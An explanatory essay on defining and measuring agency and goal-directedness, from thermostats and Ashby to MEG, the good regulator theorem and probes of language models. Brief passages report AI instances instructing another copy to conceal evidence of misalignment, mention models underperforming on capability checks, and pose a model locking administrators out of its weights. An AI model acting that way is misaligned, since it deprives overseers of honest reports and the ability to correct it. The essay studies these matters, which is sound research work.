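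In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) asked whether a machine can be fully determinate and still reorganise itself. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a profile of him, his 1962 paper claimed that self-organisation does not really exist. His own machine, the homeostat, had an upper level that could reorganise the lower one at random. The lower level's rule changes if we describe that level alone, but we can also describe both levels together as one machine following one rule.

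Smith and colleagues take the same view of software, calling changing behaviour "illusory" because a program viewed as a simple state machine only moves to a new state in which it does different things. They apply this to machine learning too, so they define adaptation by recovery from a disturbance. *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis*, lecture notes adapted from a course by Ezequiel Di Paolo, adds that the ability to adapt depends on the observer's choice of scale and detail. Di Paolo also co-wrote *Defining Agency*, which otherwise tries to avoid reference to an observer.

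### Which class is a thermostat in?

Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II. Bang-bang control means switching between fully on and fully off, so these sound like two names for the same device. Kagan and colleagues may be distinguishing thermostats with one threshold from those with a gap between two, but they don't explain the difference.

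A thermostat with one threshold doesn't fit the Class I equation either. In Class I, anyone who knows how the system works can recover the input from the output, apart from noise, but "on" could mean that the room is at 50 degrees Fahrenheit or at 60. The description of Class II explicitly allows the rule to apply a threshold. The simulation doesn't resolve this, because an outside timer switches the simulated thermostat between its two gains, whatever the input is.

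The household thermostat set to 65 degrees repeats its last output whenever the room is between 64 and 66. Storing that output makes it a Class II system. We can also describe it as having a single threshold that moves. After the output "on", the threshold is 66, and after "off", it is 64. The thermostat's output then sets the rule for its next response, which makes it a Class III system. Whether the thermostat meets this necessary condition for agency therefore depends on whether we describe its stored output as a memory or a threshold.

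### Does physical structure settle the matter?

Defenders of the three classes can reply that being able to rewrite an equation doesn't make both versions equally good descriptions of a physical system. In the bioreceptor, the mechanism that adjusts the input is separate from the memristor, so an engineer could switch it off and still have a working memristor. The plain memristor has no such separate mechanism, because its changing resistance is how it responds to voltage. The bioreceptor's adjustments are also much slower than its responses.

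These facts suggest that a rule is better defined as whatever stays nearly constant during a single response and has its own mechanism for changing. This definition puts the memristor in Class II and the bioreceptor in Class III, as the researchers intended. It would also make sense to say that a brain changes its rules when the connections between its nerve cells slowly strengthen or weaken, and only its state when a signal passes through.

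The two parts of the definition can conflict, though, and then someone has to decide which matters more. The household thermostat's threshold moves as fast as its output, which suggests that the threshold is part of the state. But if an electronic thermostat keeps its last output in a separate memory cell, an engineer could disconnect the cell and still have a working one-threshold thermostat, which suggests a separate mechanism.

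Software is an even harder case, because a computer can store a network's weights and its temporary activity in the same chips and update both with a fixed program. *A General Theory of Intelligence* says that an adaptive system's way of turning inputs into outputs changes with experience, while its designer's fixed algorithms operate at a higher level. That is a reasonable way to describe a learning program, but nothing in the hardware requires it. Relying on physical structure would also be awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who want to describe systems with the same informational properties in the same terms, whatever they are made of.

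*Adaptive Control Theory* compares a simple servo with a person doing the same tracking task. If someone reverses the sign of the input, the servo starts to make its errors worse and oscillates, while the person reverses their response in less than half a second. This difference remains whether we describe the person as having a new rule or as following an old rule in a new state. The comparison is close to Kenton and colleagues' test for finding agents, but it still assumes that the purpose is to follow the signal.

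## What do numerical measures of agency take as given?

A test for adaptation gives a yes-or-no answer, as do most tests for boundaries, causes and goals, so people who draw the line in different places can keep arguing about whether a thermostat is an agent. A measure of how agent-like a system is could remove the need for a line by giving a thermostat a low score and a person a high one. Researchers have proposed several such measures, but all of them require some information first, and supplying it usually means making the same choices that the yes-or-no tests require.

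### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's stances into a competition between two kinds of prediction. To describe a system as a device, one gives its rule for turning inputs into outputs. To describe it as an agent, one gives a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for that goal. Any system allows both kinds of description, so they ask which kind predicts its behaviour better:

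P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed actions according to the agent descriptions, and M_d is their probability according to the device descriptions. Each is a weighted average over many descriptions, and the weights (called priors) reflect how plausible the observer finds each description before seeing the actions. The formula initially treats agents and devices as equally likely.

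If a measure of agency compares how briefly a system can be described by its rule and by its goal, a thermostat would probably score near the middle, since "heat when it is cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo's policy network is a clearer case of an agent. It only reacts to the board, but describing its rule would take a huge list of numbers, while its goal is just to win at Go.

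The test of the formula used a grid of squares with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right along routes that the experimenter chooses. The only agents considered want to reach one of the balloons, and take a best move with probability 1 − ε, where the error rate ε is unknown. The devices respond only to the kind of square in front of them and their own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules, before allowing for mistakes.

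The numbers below are the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Route | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
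| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Most of these verdicts match what a person watching the triangle would say. But the triangle that changes direction halfway is judged a device or an agent, with overwhelming odds either way, depending on whether the observer has allowed for agents that change their minds. The verdict on the wall-following triangle may also depend on the list of goals. Someone might say that it wants to avoid walls, but the calculation only compared its rule with four desires for balloons. Orseau and colleagues think that a rule as simple as "turn right at a wall" makes talk of wanting unnecessary, and they may be right, but the calculation doesn't test that.

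### Ten steps to the right

A simpler route shows how much the result depends on the list of devices. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right across open floor. Moving right is the only best move for one of the balloons and never a best move for the other three. For a device, all ten steps happen in the same situation.

An agent that wants the right-hand balloon and errs with probability ε makes ten best moves in a row with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, and the average of this over all values of ε is 1/11. That balloon has a weight of 1/4, and the others contribute almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/44. For the devices, the average over all possible noisy rules for this situation is

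M_d = 3! × 10! / 13! = 1/286.

The probability of an agent is therefore (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87.

An observer who considers only four devices, each always moving in its own fixed direction, will disagree. One of the four fits the route perfectly, so M_d is 1/4 and the probability that the system is an agent is about 0.08. If those four devices can also make mistakes at an unknown rate, as the agents do, M_d is about 1/44 and the probability rises to one half.

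| Devices the observer considers | Probability of an agent after 10 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every noisy rule | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Four that always move one way | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The same four, with mistakes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The longer the observers watch, the more they disagree. People with different priors normally come to agree as they see more evidence, but this requires them to give some weight to the same possibilities. Here, the observer with four devices gives a quarter of the weight to the exact rule "always move right", while an observer who spreads the weight smoothly over all noisy rules gives it none.

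One way to avoid choosing a list is to include every device that a computer program could describe. Under Solomonoff's prior, a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more weight. Some of these programs contain an interpreter, which takes a goal and works out the best action. If the interpreter is 200 bits long, anyone who can state an agent's goal in *n* bits can describe the same agent as a device in about *n* + 200 bits. The evidence for "agent" can then never exceed about 200 bits, however long the observer watches. With an equally broad list of goals, the evidence for "device" is similarly limited, because the copying function turns any definite rule into a goal by adding only a small, fixed number of bits.

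The gap between the two descriptions therefore has a limit, which depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planning command, the interpreter needs almost no code, so no system can score far above one half.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. A device description that plans ahead is then penalized for the time its planning takes, but the agent descriptions are not, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by lowering the weight of each goal, for example from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ), which again means setting the balance between agents and devices by hand. They acknowledge this, and call the probability subjective because it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

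### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, as how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. This measure does not use a list of devices.

Their example is another mouse, this time on a floor that isn't icy. The cheese is to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse observes which, and goes towards it 80% of the time. To calculate its MEG,

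1. The observer chooses the variables, here the position of the cheese (*S*), the mouse's move (*D*) and whether it gets the cheese (*T*). The observer also nominates *D* as the decision and proposes a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. The next step is to work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at each level of competence. Many policies may earn the same average utility, so the observer takes the most random of them, which assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. Here this gives a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) of going towards the cheese. A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and a higher β makes it more reliable.
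3. The observer picks the β that best predicts the real mouse. This is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8.
4. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction, minus what a coin toss would give:

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The score of 0.19 depends on the goal and the set of variables as well as the mouse, so the same mouse gets different scores when the goal or variables change.

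| Goal and variables | MEG |
|---|---|
| Get the cheese | 0.19 |
| Avoid the cheese | 0.19 |
| Go left | 0 |
| Any goal, with the cheese's position left out | 0 |

The mouse goes left half the time overall. A mouse that wanted to go left would have no reason to do so more often when the cheese is there, so the goal of going left predicts the moves no better than a coin toss. If the observer leaves out the cheese's position, the moves look random and no goal can predict them better than chance, so even a mouse that never missed the cheese would score 0.

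Getting and avoiding the cheese have the same score because MEG doesn't change when someone multiplies a utility function by any nonzero number, including a negative one, or adds a constant. Some invariance of this kind is essential because utility has no natural unit. A more obvious method, which plugs the utility function straight into a standard model of behaviour, would make a perfect cheese-finder look more goal-directed if getting the cheese counted as 2 instead of 1. MacDermott and colleagues also defend the invariance for negative numbers, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and consistently missing the cheese isn't an accident either. They add that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

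The thermostat in the three-temperature room shows why one might want the minus sign. Suppose the goal is for the next minute's temperature to be as close to 20 degrees as possible. With a heater, the room alternates between 20 and 21. At 21 the goal correctly predicts "off", but at 20 both outputs do equally well, so the goal predicts nothing. The thermostat's average score is 0.35 per minute. Now suppose the heater is replaced with a cooler and the room has dropped to 19. Switching on keeps the room at 19, and switching off would let it warm to 20. The thermostat always switches on, which is the worst output for the goal, but it scores the full 0.69. Without the minus sign, it therefore seems twice as goal-directed towards 20 degrees with the cooler as with the heater.

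### A walk along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff between them. Each step on the goal square earns 10, each step on the cliff loses 10, and any other step loses 1. Wind pushes the agent up an extra square with probability 0.3. They calculated MEG for the actual reward function, and used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy.

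In one experiment, they made the best policy worse by adding random moves.

| Share of moves made at random | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. But with one random move in ten, the score is about eleven times higher if the observer searches for a goal than if the observer assumes the actual one. The policy's score for the actual reward falls from 37.8 without random moves to 2.4 with them, probably because of the cliff. An agent that almost always moves well should almost never step off it, so a few random steps make the actual reward a poor predictor of the agent's moves.

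In the other experiment, the policy was always the best one, but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, and success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The search for a utility function gave scores between 32 and 36 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted it better than the actual goal did. (For the one-square goal, the search found 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the actual reward. The search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.)

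### What MEG leaves out

MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the utility function can refer to a system's outputs, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. They avoid this by letting the utility function refer only to the results of the outputs, such as the squares the agent visits. But if a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. They therefore recommend treating MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, since a low score may only mean that those variables lack the evidence.

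The score also depends on the environment. Two policies that agree almost everywhere can get very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that recalculating MEG after changing the environment might separate real goals from ones that merely happen to fit, but they leave this to later work. Calculating MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

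Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases aren't problems for MEG. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none, so wandering at random is as good as any other way of looking. In another, a mouse beside a black hole will fall in whichever way it goes. All moves are equally good for the goal in both cases, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict the mouse's moves, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG gives 0 when there is no cheese, but object that all behaviour then gets the highest possible score. This seems harmless, since that score is also 0.

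A better objection is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in the cheese or an end to its hunger. If these always come together in the maze, MEG will be the same for all of them. A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues helps with part of this. If the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, it scores at least as high for some goal about the cheese as for any goal about hunger. An observer who ignores the mouse's hunger will therefore still see its goal-directedness. The theorem doesn't help to decide whether the mouse wants the cheese or the protein in it.

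Measuring agency is also harder when two mice race for the same cheese, because the best move for each may depend on what the other does. The observer then needs assumptions from game theory about whether the mice cooperate and what they know about each other, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measuring goal-directedness reveals only "the relation between a system and the modeling framework", not a property of the system. But a relation can be objective. Once an observer has chosen the position of the cheese, the move and the result as the variables, the mouse's score for getting the cheese is 0.19, regardless of what the observer prefers. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the use of such measures in suitable settings if people state their assumptions.

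MacDermott and colleagues hope that looking inside a system will eventually help with the choice of variables. In a simple test of this approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals have no unique signature in a network's weights. The test is weak evidence for that conclusion, because sorting points into two groups is barely a goal and other classifiers might have found a difference that these missed.

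### Can we read a machine's states as beliefs?

Other researchers start with a system's inner states and ask whether an observer could consistently treat them as beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022) do this in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* for a machine that updates its internal state after each input and gives an output that depends only on that state. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the true state of the world and has to infer it from clues.

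An interpretation map ψ assigns a belief to each internal state *m*. The belief ψ(*m*) is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the world. The reading is consistent if it passes two checks:

- When the machine moves from *m* to *m*′ after an input, ψ(*m*′) has to be the belief that Bayes' rule gives someone who started with ψ(*m*) and received that input.
- The machine's output ω(*m*) has to be the best action for someone with the belief ψ(*m*). In symbols, ω(*m*) = π\*(ψ(*m*)), where π\* is the best policy for the decision problem.

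This measure gives a yes-or-no answer, although both checks are numerical. Biehl and Virgo illustrate it with a decision problem that E. J. Sondik published in 1978, in which the hidden state is either 1 or 2. The machine stores a number *m* between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. The observer interprets *m* as the probability the machine assigns to the hidden state being 1.

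Suppose *m* is 0, so that the machine is "certain" of hidden state 2. It outputs 1. According to the decision problem, the hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the machine next receives input 2 with probability 0.8 in hidden state 1 and 0.4 in hidden state 2. If input 2 arrives, Bayes' rule gives a probability for hidden state 1 of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

The machine's own formula for this case is *m*′ = 2 + 20/(3*m* − 15), which also gives 2/3 when *m* is 0. The formula contains nothing about beliefs, but it gives the right answer for every *m* below the threshold, and another formula does so above it. The outputs are also the best ones if the numbers in the decision problem are costs. (Biehl and Virgo label them as rewards, but then the outputs would be the wrong way round, and the title of Sondik's paper refers to costs.) This reading would fail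 if someone moved the threshold to 0.5, even if the observer found it attractive.

When one reading of a machine fails, another may still be consistent. Take any machine that follows a definite rule, and suppose it "believes" in a hidden copy of itself that receives the same inputs. The machine's state always matches the copy's, so its beliefs update correctly. If the reward is 1 for giving the same output as the copy, its outputs are also the best ones. This is the copying function again, and it works for a thermostat as well as for a chess computer. So we learn little from the fact that a machine has some consistent reading, and more from the fact that it fits a decision problem someone specified in advance.

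Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such a reading, so the observer's choice is part of the agent by definition. They don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs, and their definition excludes anything that updates its beliefs only approximately. But whether a reading is consistent depends on the machine, not on its surroundings. If someone connects Sondik's machine to a world that works differently, its beliefs become false, but it still updates them correctly.

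### When regulators have models

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Their proof covered only some regulators, and artificial life researchers have since built many robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version that covers every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model.

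An observer first chooses a good set G, which contains the combined states of system and environment that count as success. The system is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R, a non-empty part of G that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then define a belief and a norm for each internal state *x*:

ψ(*x*) = all environment states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in R;

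φ(*x*) = all environment states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in G.

Here a belief is a list of the states the environment might be in, without probabilities, and the norm is a list of the environment states that satisfy the goal. The theorem is that R is a regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently, at least one internal state has a belief that lists at least one environment state, and every belief lists only states in the norm.

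The thermostat in the three-temperature room is small enough to check by hand. After each reading, it sets its internal state to "on" at 19 or 20 and to "off" at 21. Let G be all the combinations of state and temperature in which the room is at 20 or 21. From "on" at 20, the room warms to 21 and the thermostat changes to "off". From there, the room cools to 20 and the thermostat changes back to "on". So "on" at 20 and "off" at 21 form a regulating set. Adding "on" at 21 gives a larger one, because the room then stays at 21, its maximum, and the thermostat changes to "off".

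| Regulating set | Belief when "on" | Belief when "off" |
|---|---|---|
| "On" at 20, "off" at 21 | The room is at 20 | The room is at 21 |
| The same, plus "on" at 21 | The room is at 20 or 21 | The room is at 21 |

Both readings are consistent, and no further fact about the thermostat makes one of them correct. But not every choice of G works. If G contains only combinations in which the room is at 19, there is no regulating set, because the thermostat switches on at 19 and warms the room. Without a cooler, an observer therefore can't read the thermostat as a regulator that keeps the room at 19.

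A doorstop is a good regulator too, if the observer's aim is an open door. It has only one internal state, so it has one unchanging belief, roughly "the door is in one of the positions I want, and will stay that way". Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and don't recommend taking it seriously. A detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, is at the other extreme. Most of the robots that seemed to be counterexamples probably lie in between. The theorem doesn't measure how trivial a model is, so it isn't enough on its own to distinguish systems like the detective from systems like the doorstop.

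Virgo and colleagues write that the norms and beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself". They say an observer has to choose the system and its boundary, what the system is trying to do, and how it is supposed to be doing it. But they don't think the result is arbitrary, because the patterns in the system's behaviour that make a reading possible are real, as Dennett argued about the stockbroker.

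### What changes with the frame and what doesn't

Anyone who makes the same choices gets the same number from these calculations, and some of the choices don't affect the result. MEG, for example, doesn't depend on the unit of utility or on whether the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms. Those labels can change the answer from Kenton and colleagues' causal test, even if the causal structure is the same. Under Solomonoff's prior, changing the programming language can shift the evidence for "agent" by only a limited number of bits, but that may be enough to reverse the conclusion.

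It is harder to remove a measure's dependence on the choice of variables. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) proposes three conditions for agency, using measures of uncertainty. The present state must not completely determine the system's action, the action must make a difference to the next state beyond what the present state predicts, and predicting forwards in time must be harder or easier than predicting backwards. The first condition is H(A | S) > 0, where H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action A that remains once the state S is known. The household thermostat repeats its last output when the room is near 65 degrees. If S is only the temperature, the output near 65 degrees could be "on" or "off", so the thermostat meets the condition. If S also includes the last output, no uncertainty remains and the thermostat fails the condition.

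Virgo and colleagues suggest two mathematical ways to remove the observer. One is to study every possible boundary, goal and method at once, and the other is to score them and prefer the best. MEG with an unknown utility function already does a little of the second, since it takes the highest score over a class of goals. But someone still has to specify the class, and if it includes the copying function, every fixed rule looks perfectly goal-directed.

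These calculations all take the boundary between system and environment as given. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, Biehl and Virgo start from a given machine, and MacDermott and colleagues need someone to specify which variables might be decisions. In the good regulator theorem, system and environment have almost symmetrical roles. With only small changes to the mathematics, an observer could use the same regulating set to treat the room as the agent, with beliefs about the thermostat.

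## What do tests on language models show?

A thermostat's casing suggests where to draw the line between the system and its environment, but a language model has nothing comparable. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to work out what text should come next, and it does nothing until other software runs it.

Suppose a travel company uses a language model for a booking assistant called Max. Thousands of customers chat with Max at once, in separate conversations. A control program passes the text back and forth, looks up flights and stores customers' details. If Max steers a customer towards an expensive hotel, at least four things could be the agent that did the steering:

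- the weights, which are the same in every conversation and may also be writing code for a bank;
- the running conversation, which has its own text and its own task, and ends when the customer leaves;
- the character, Max, who would survive if the company switched to a competitor's model and kept the same instructions;
- the whole system of model, tools, stored memory and control program, without which nobody's hotel gets booked.

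On the first answer there is one agent, and on the second there are thousands.

People who test language models tend to decide what counts as the agent when they design the test. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, treat goal-directedness as an intrinsic property of the model, which suggests that the agent is the weights. OpenAI (2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, comes closer to treating the whole system as the agent, arguing that tests rarely measure a model apart from the software around it.

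One kind of incident makes more sense if the agent is the single conversation rather than the weights. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions that OpenAI's incident reports on its model GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance (another running copy) to conceal evidence of misalignment. If the weights are the agent, the agent was instructing itself, as people do when they leave themselves notes. But each copy works from its own text, and one can know things that the other doesn't. The character is the hardest candidate to test separately, because the instructions that create it usually also set the task.

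### Do models try as hard as they can?

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make the effort. Everitt and colleagues wanted to measure only the effort, so they defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

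A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it could, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by about 8% on average. Averaging four readings halves the error. Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres tall. A random tower averages 16 centimetres. The score is the model's improvement over random divided by the improvement it is capable of. If a model measures well enough to average 17.8 but averages 17.2, its score is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A less capable model that could average only 17.0 scores 1 if it reaches that average, although its towers are shorter.

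Everitt and colleagues tested what a model could do by giving it the smaller task of reporting the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building the towers while some actions went wrong and unrelated Wikipedia passages appeared. The hardest task combined all of this with measuring.

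The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task. On the two tasks that required measuring, every model fell short of full goal-directedness, except possibly Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so.

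The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a further test, where a tower of blocks falls down and the model can rebuild it or give up. This is the main evidence for calling goal-directedness intrinsic, and it suggests that something in the weights affects the results. But the prompt affects them too. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. A person's persistence also varies with encouragement, and we still consider it a trait of that person, so goal-directedness could still be a property of the weights. But each score depends on both the weights and the prompt. The evidence is also limited to models that are now old and tasks that all used blocks.

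A larger problem is that the score measures goal-directedness only toward the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly. If so, a model that measures each block once might score 0.67 for "build the tallest tower" and close to 1 for "build a decent tower in few steps". Unlike MEG, the method corrects for ability, but someone still has to supply the goal.

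The test also requires the model to perform as well as it can on the small tasks. If it underperforms on those too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

### A map inside the model

Researchers can record the internal activity that leads to each of a language model's outputs, whereas nobody at the table could see how Alice decided to call Bob's bet. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this activity in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid of squares towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

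The first tests measured only behaviour, with ten attempts at each of 300 grids. The model took the best available step 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping its start and goal made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was heading for the goal square and wasn't just following a habit such as "go right".

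Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken steps went towards it. They conjecture that the goal in the prompt was competing with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the conversation and the weights favoured slightly different behaviour, and the agent's goal may depend on which of the two we consider.

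The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. The probe classified each square as holding the model, the goal, a wall or open floor, or as lying outside the grid. It was right about 70% of the time, and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, was right 39% of the time on grids where the first probe reached 76%.

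The resulting map gives a second way to judge each step. If a step is wrong on the real grid but right on the map, the model may have been trying to reach the goal with poor information.

| Density of walls | Best steps on the real grid | Best steps on the decoded map | Mistakes that were right on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (a maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

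Averaged over grid sizes, the map accounts for 57.9% of the mistakes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a blurred picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because on open ground two of the four possible steps usually lead towards any given square, so a map with the goal in a random place would also account for quite a few mistakes. The real grid also predicts the model's steps better than the map does, at 87% against 82.5% on average. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred position to its single most likely square.

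A separate probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. Just after the model finished reasoning, the probe got the first step right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning began, the probe got all of the first five steps right 7.3% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

### Does looking inside narrow the choice of goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a safety researcher who wants to know whether a language model is trying to block administrators' access to its weights. Seeing the model lock an administrator out wouldn't settle this, because it might only be trying to finish a job without interruption.

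A map like the one in GPT-OSS-20B helps with part of this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how she pursues it. Evidence about how a system represents its surroundings rules out some explanations of its behaviour, since it can help distinguish a model that walks away from the goal because it has the location wrong from one that doesn't care about reaching it. But the map doesn't show what the model is trying to do. A model told to stay as far from the goal square as possible would also need to know where the square was, and a probe might find the same map.

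The researchers also chose the labels, which included "goal" but not "key". This probe therefore couldn't have shown whether the model represented a key as something to reach, although the model's behaviour suggests that it may have done. Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that a probe's results depend on how its users interpret internal states. In one of their examples, a mouse has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. An inspection of its brain might find "yellow thing", and the inspector would need to know about the mouse's surroundings to identify the goal as cheese. They also argue that different systems may pursue the same goal by completely different internal means, so a probe that works on one system may fail on another.

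This would explain why their classifiers couldn't tell from a small network's raw weights which task it had learned. It is consistent with the success of Arghal and colleagues, who trained their probe on the activity of the same model they then studied. There may also be no stored goal to find. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task. Such tracking could guide behaviour without a separate record of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of several interacting agents. This avoids interpreting internal states, but researchers would still have to decide what to include in a realistic simulation.

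Changing the model's internal activity would give stronger evidence than reading it. If a researcher could shift the place that the model represents as the goal, and the model then headed for the new place, that representation would be steering the model, however anyone described it. Arghal and colleagues made a first attempt by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's steps only when they replaced the activity at every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the output. Replacing a single layer's activity at the formatting markers near the end of the prompt had no effect, even though the probe had read the map from that kind of place. The model may therefore not use the map in the form that the probe finds.

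So internal evidence can narrow the choice of goal, and a successful intervention would narrow it much further. But this evidence is used to choose among possible goals that someone has listed, and in this case the list was short.

### One model, two scores

Some performance tests show how much depends on what counts as the system. They don't measure agency, but they require the same decision about where the system's boundary lies. ARC-AGI-3 scores how efficiently a system solves unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, compared with people. A model plays the games through a harness, the software that passes it inputs and carries out its outputs. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reports in its 2026 results, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

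With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model's hidden reasoning stays available between requests, and the software condenses long conversations to fit the context window.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
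| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize also wants to measure the model's intelligence without the human intelligence that goes into building software for a particular task. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

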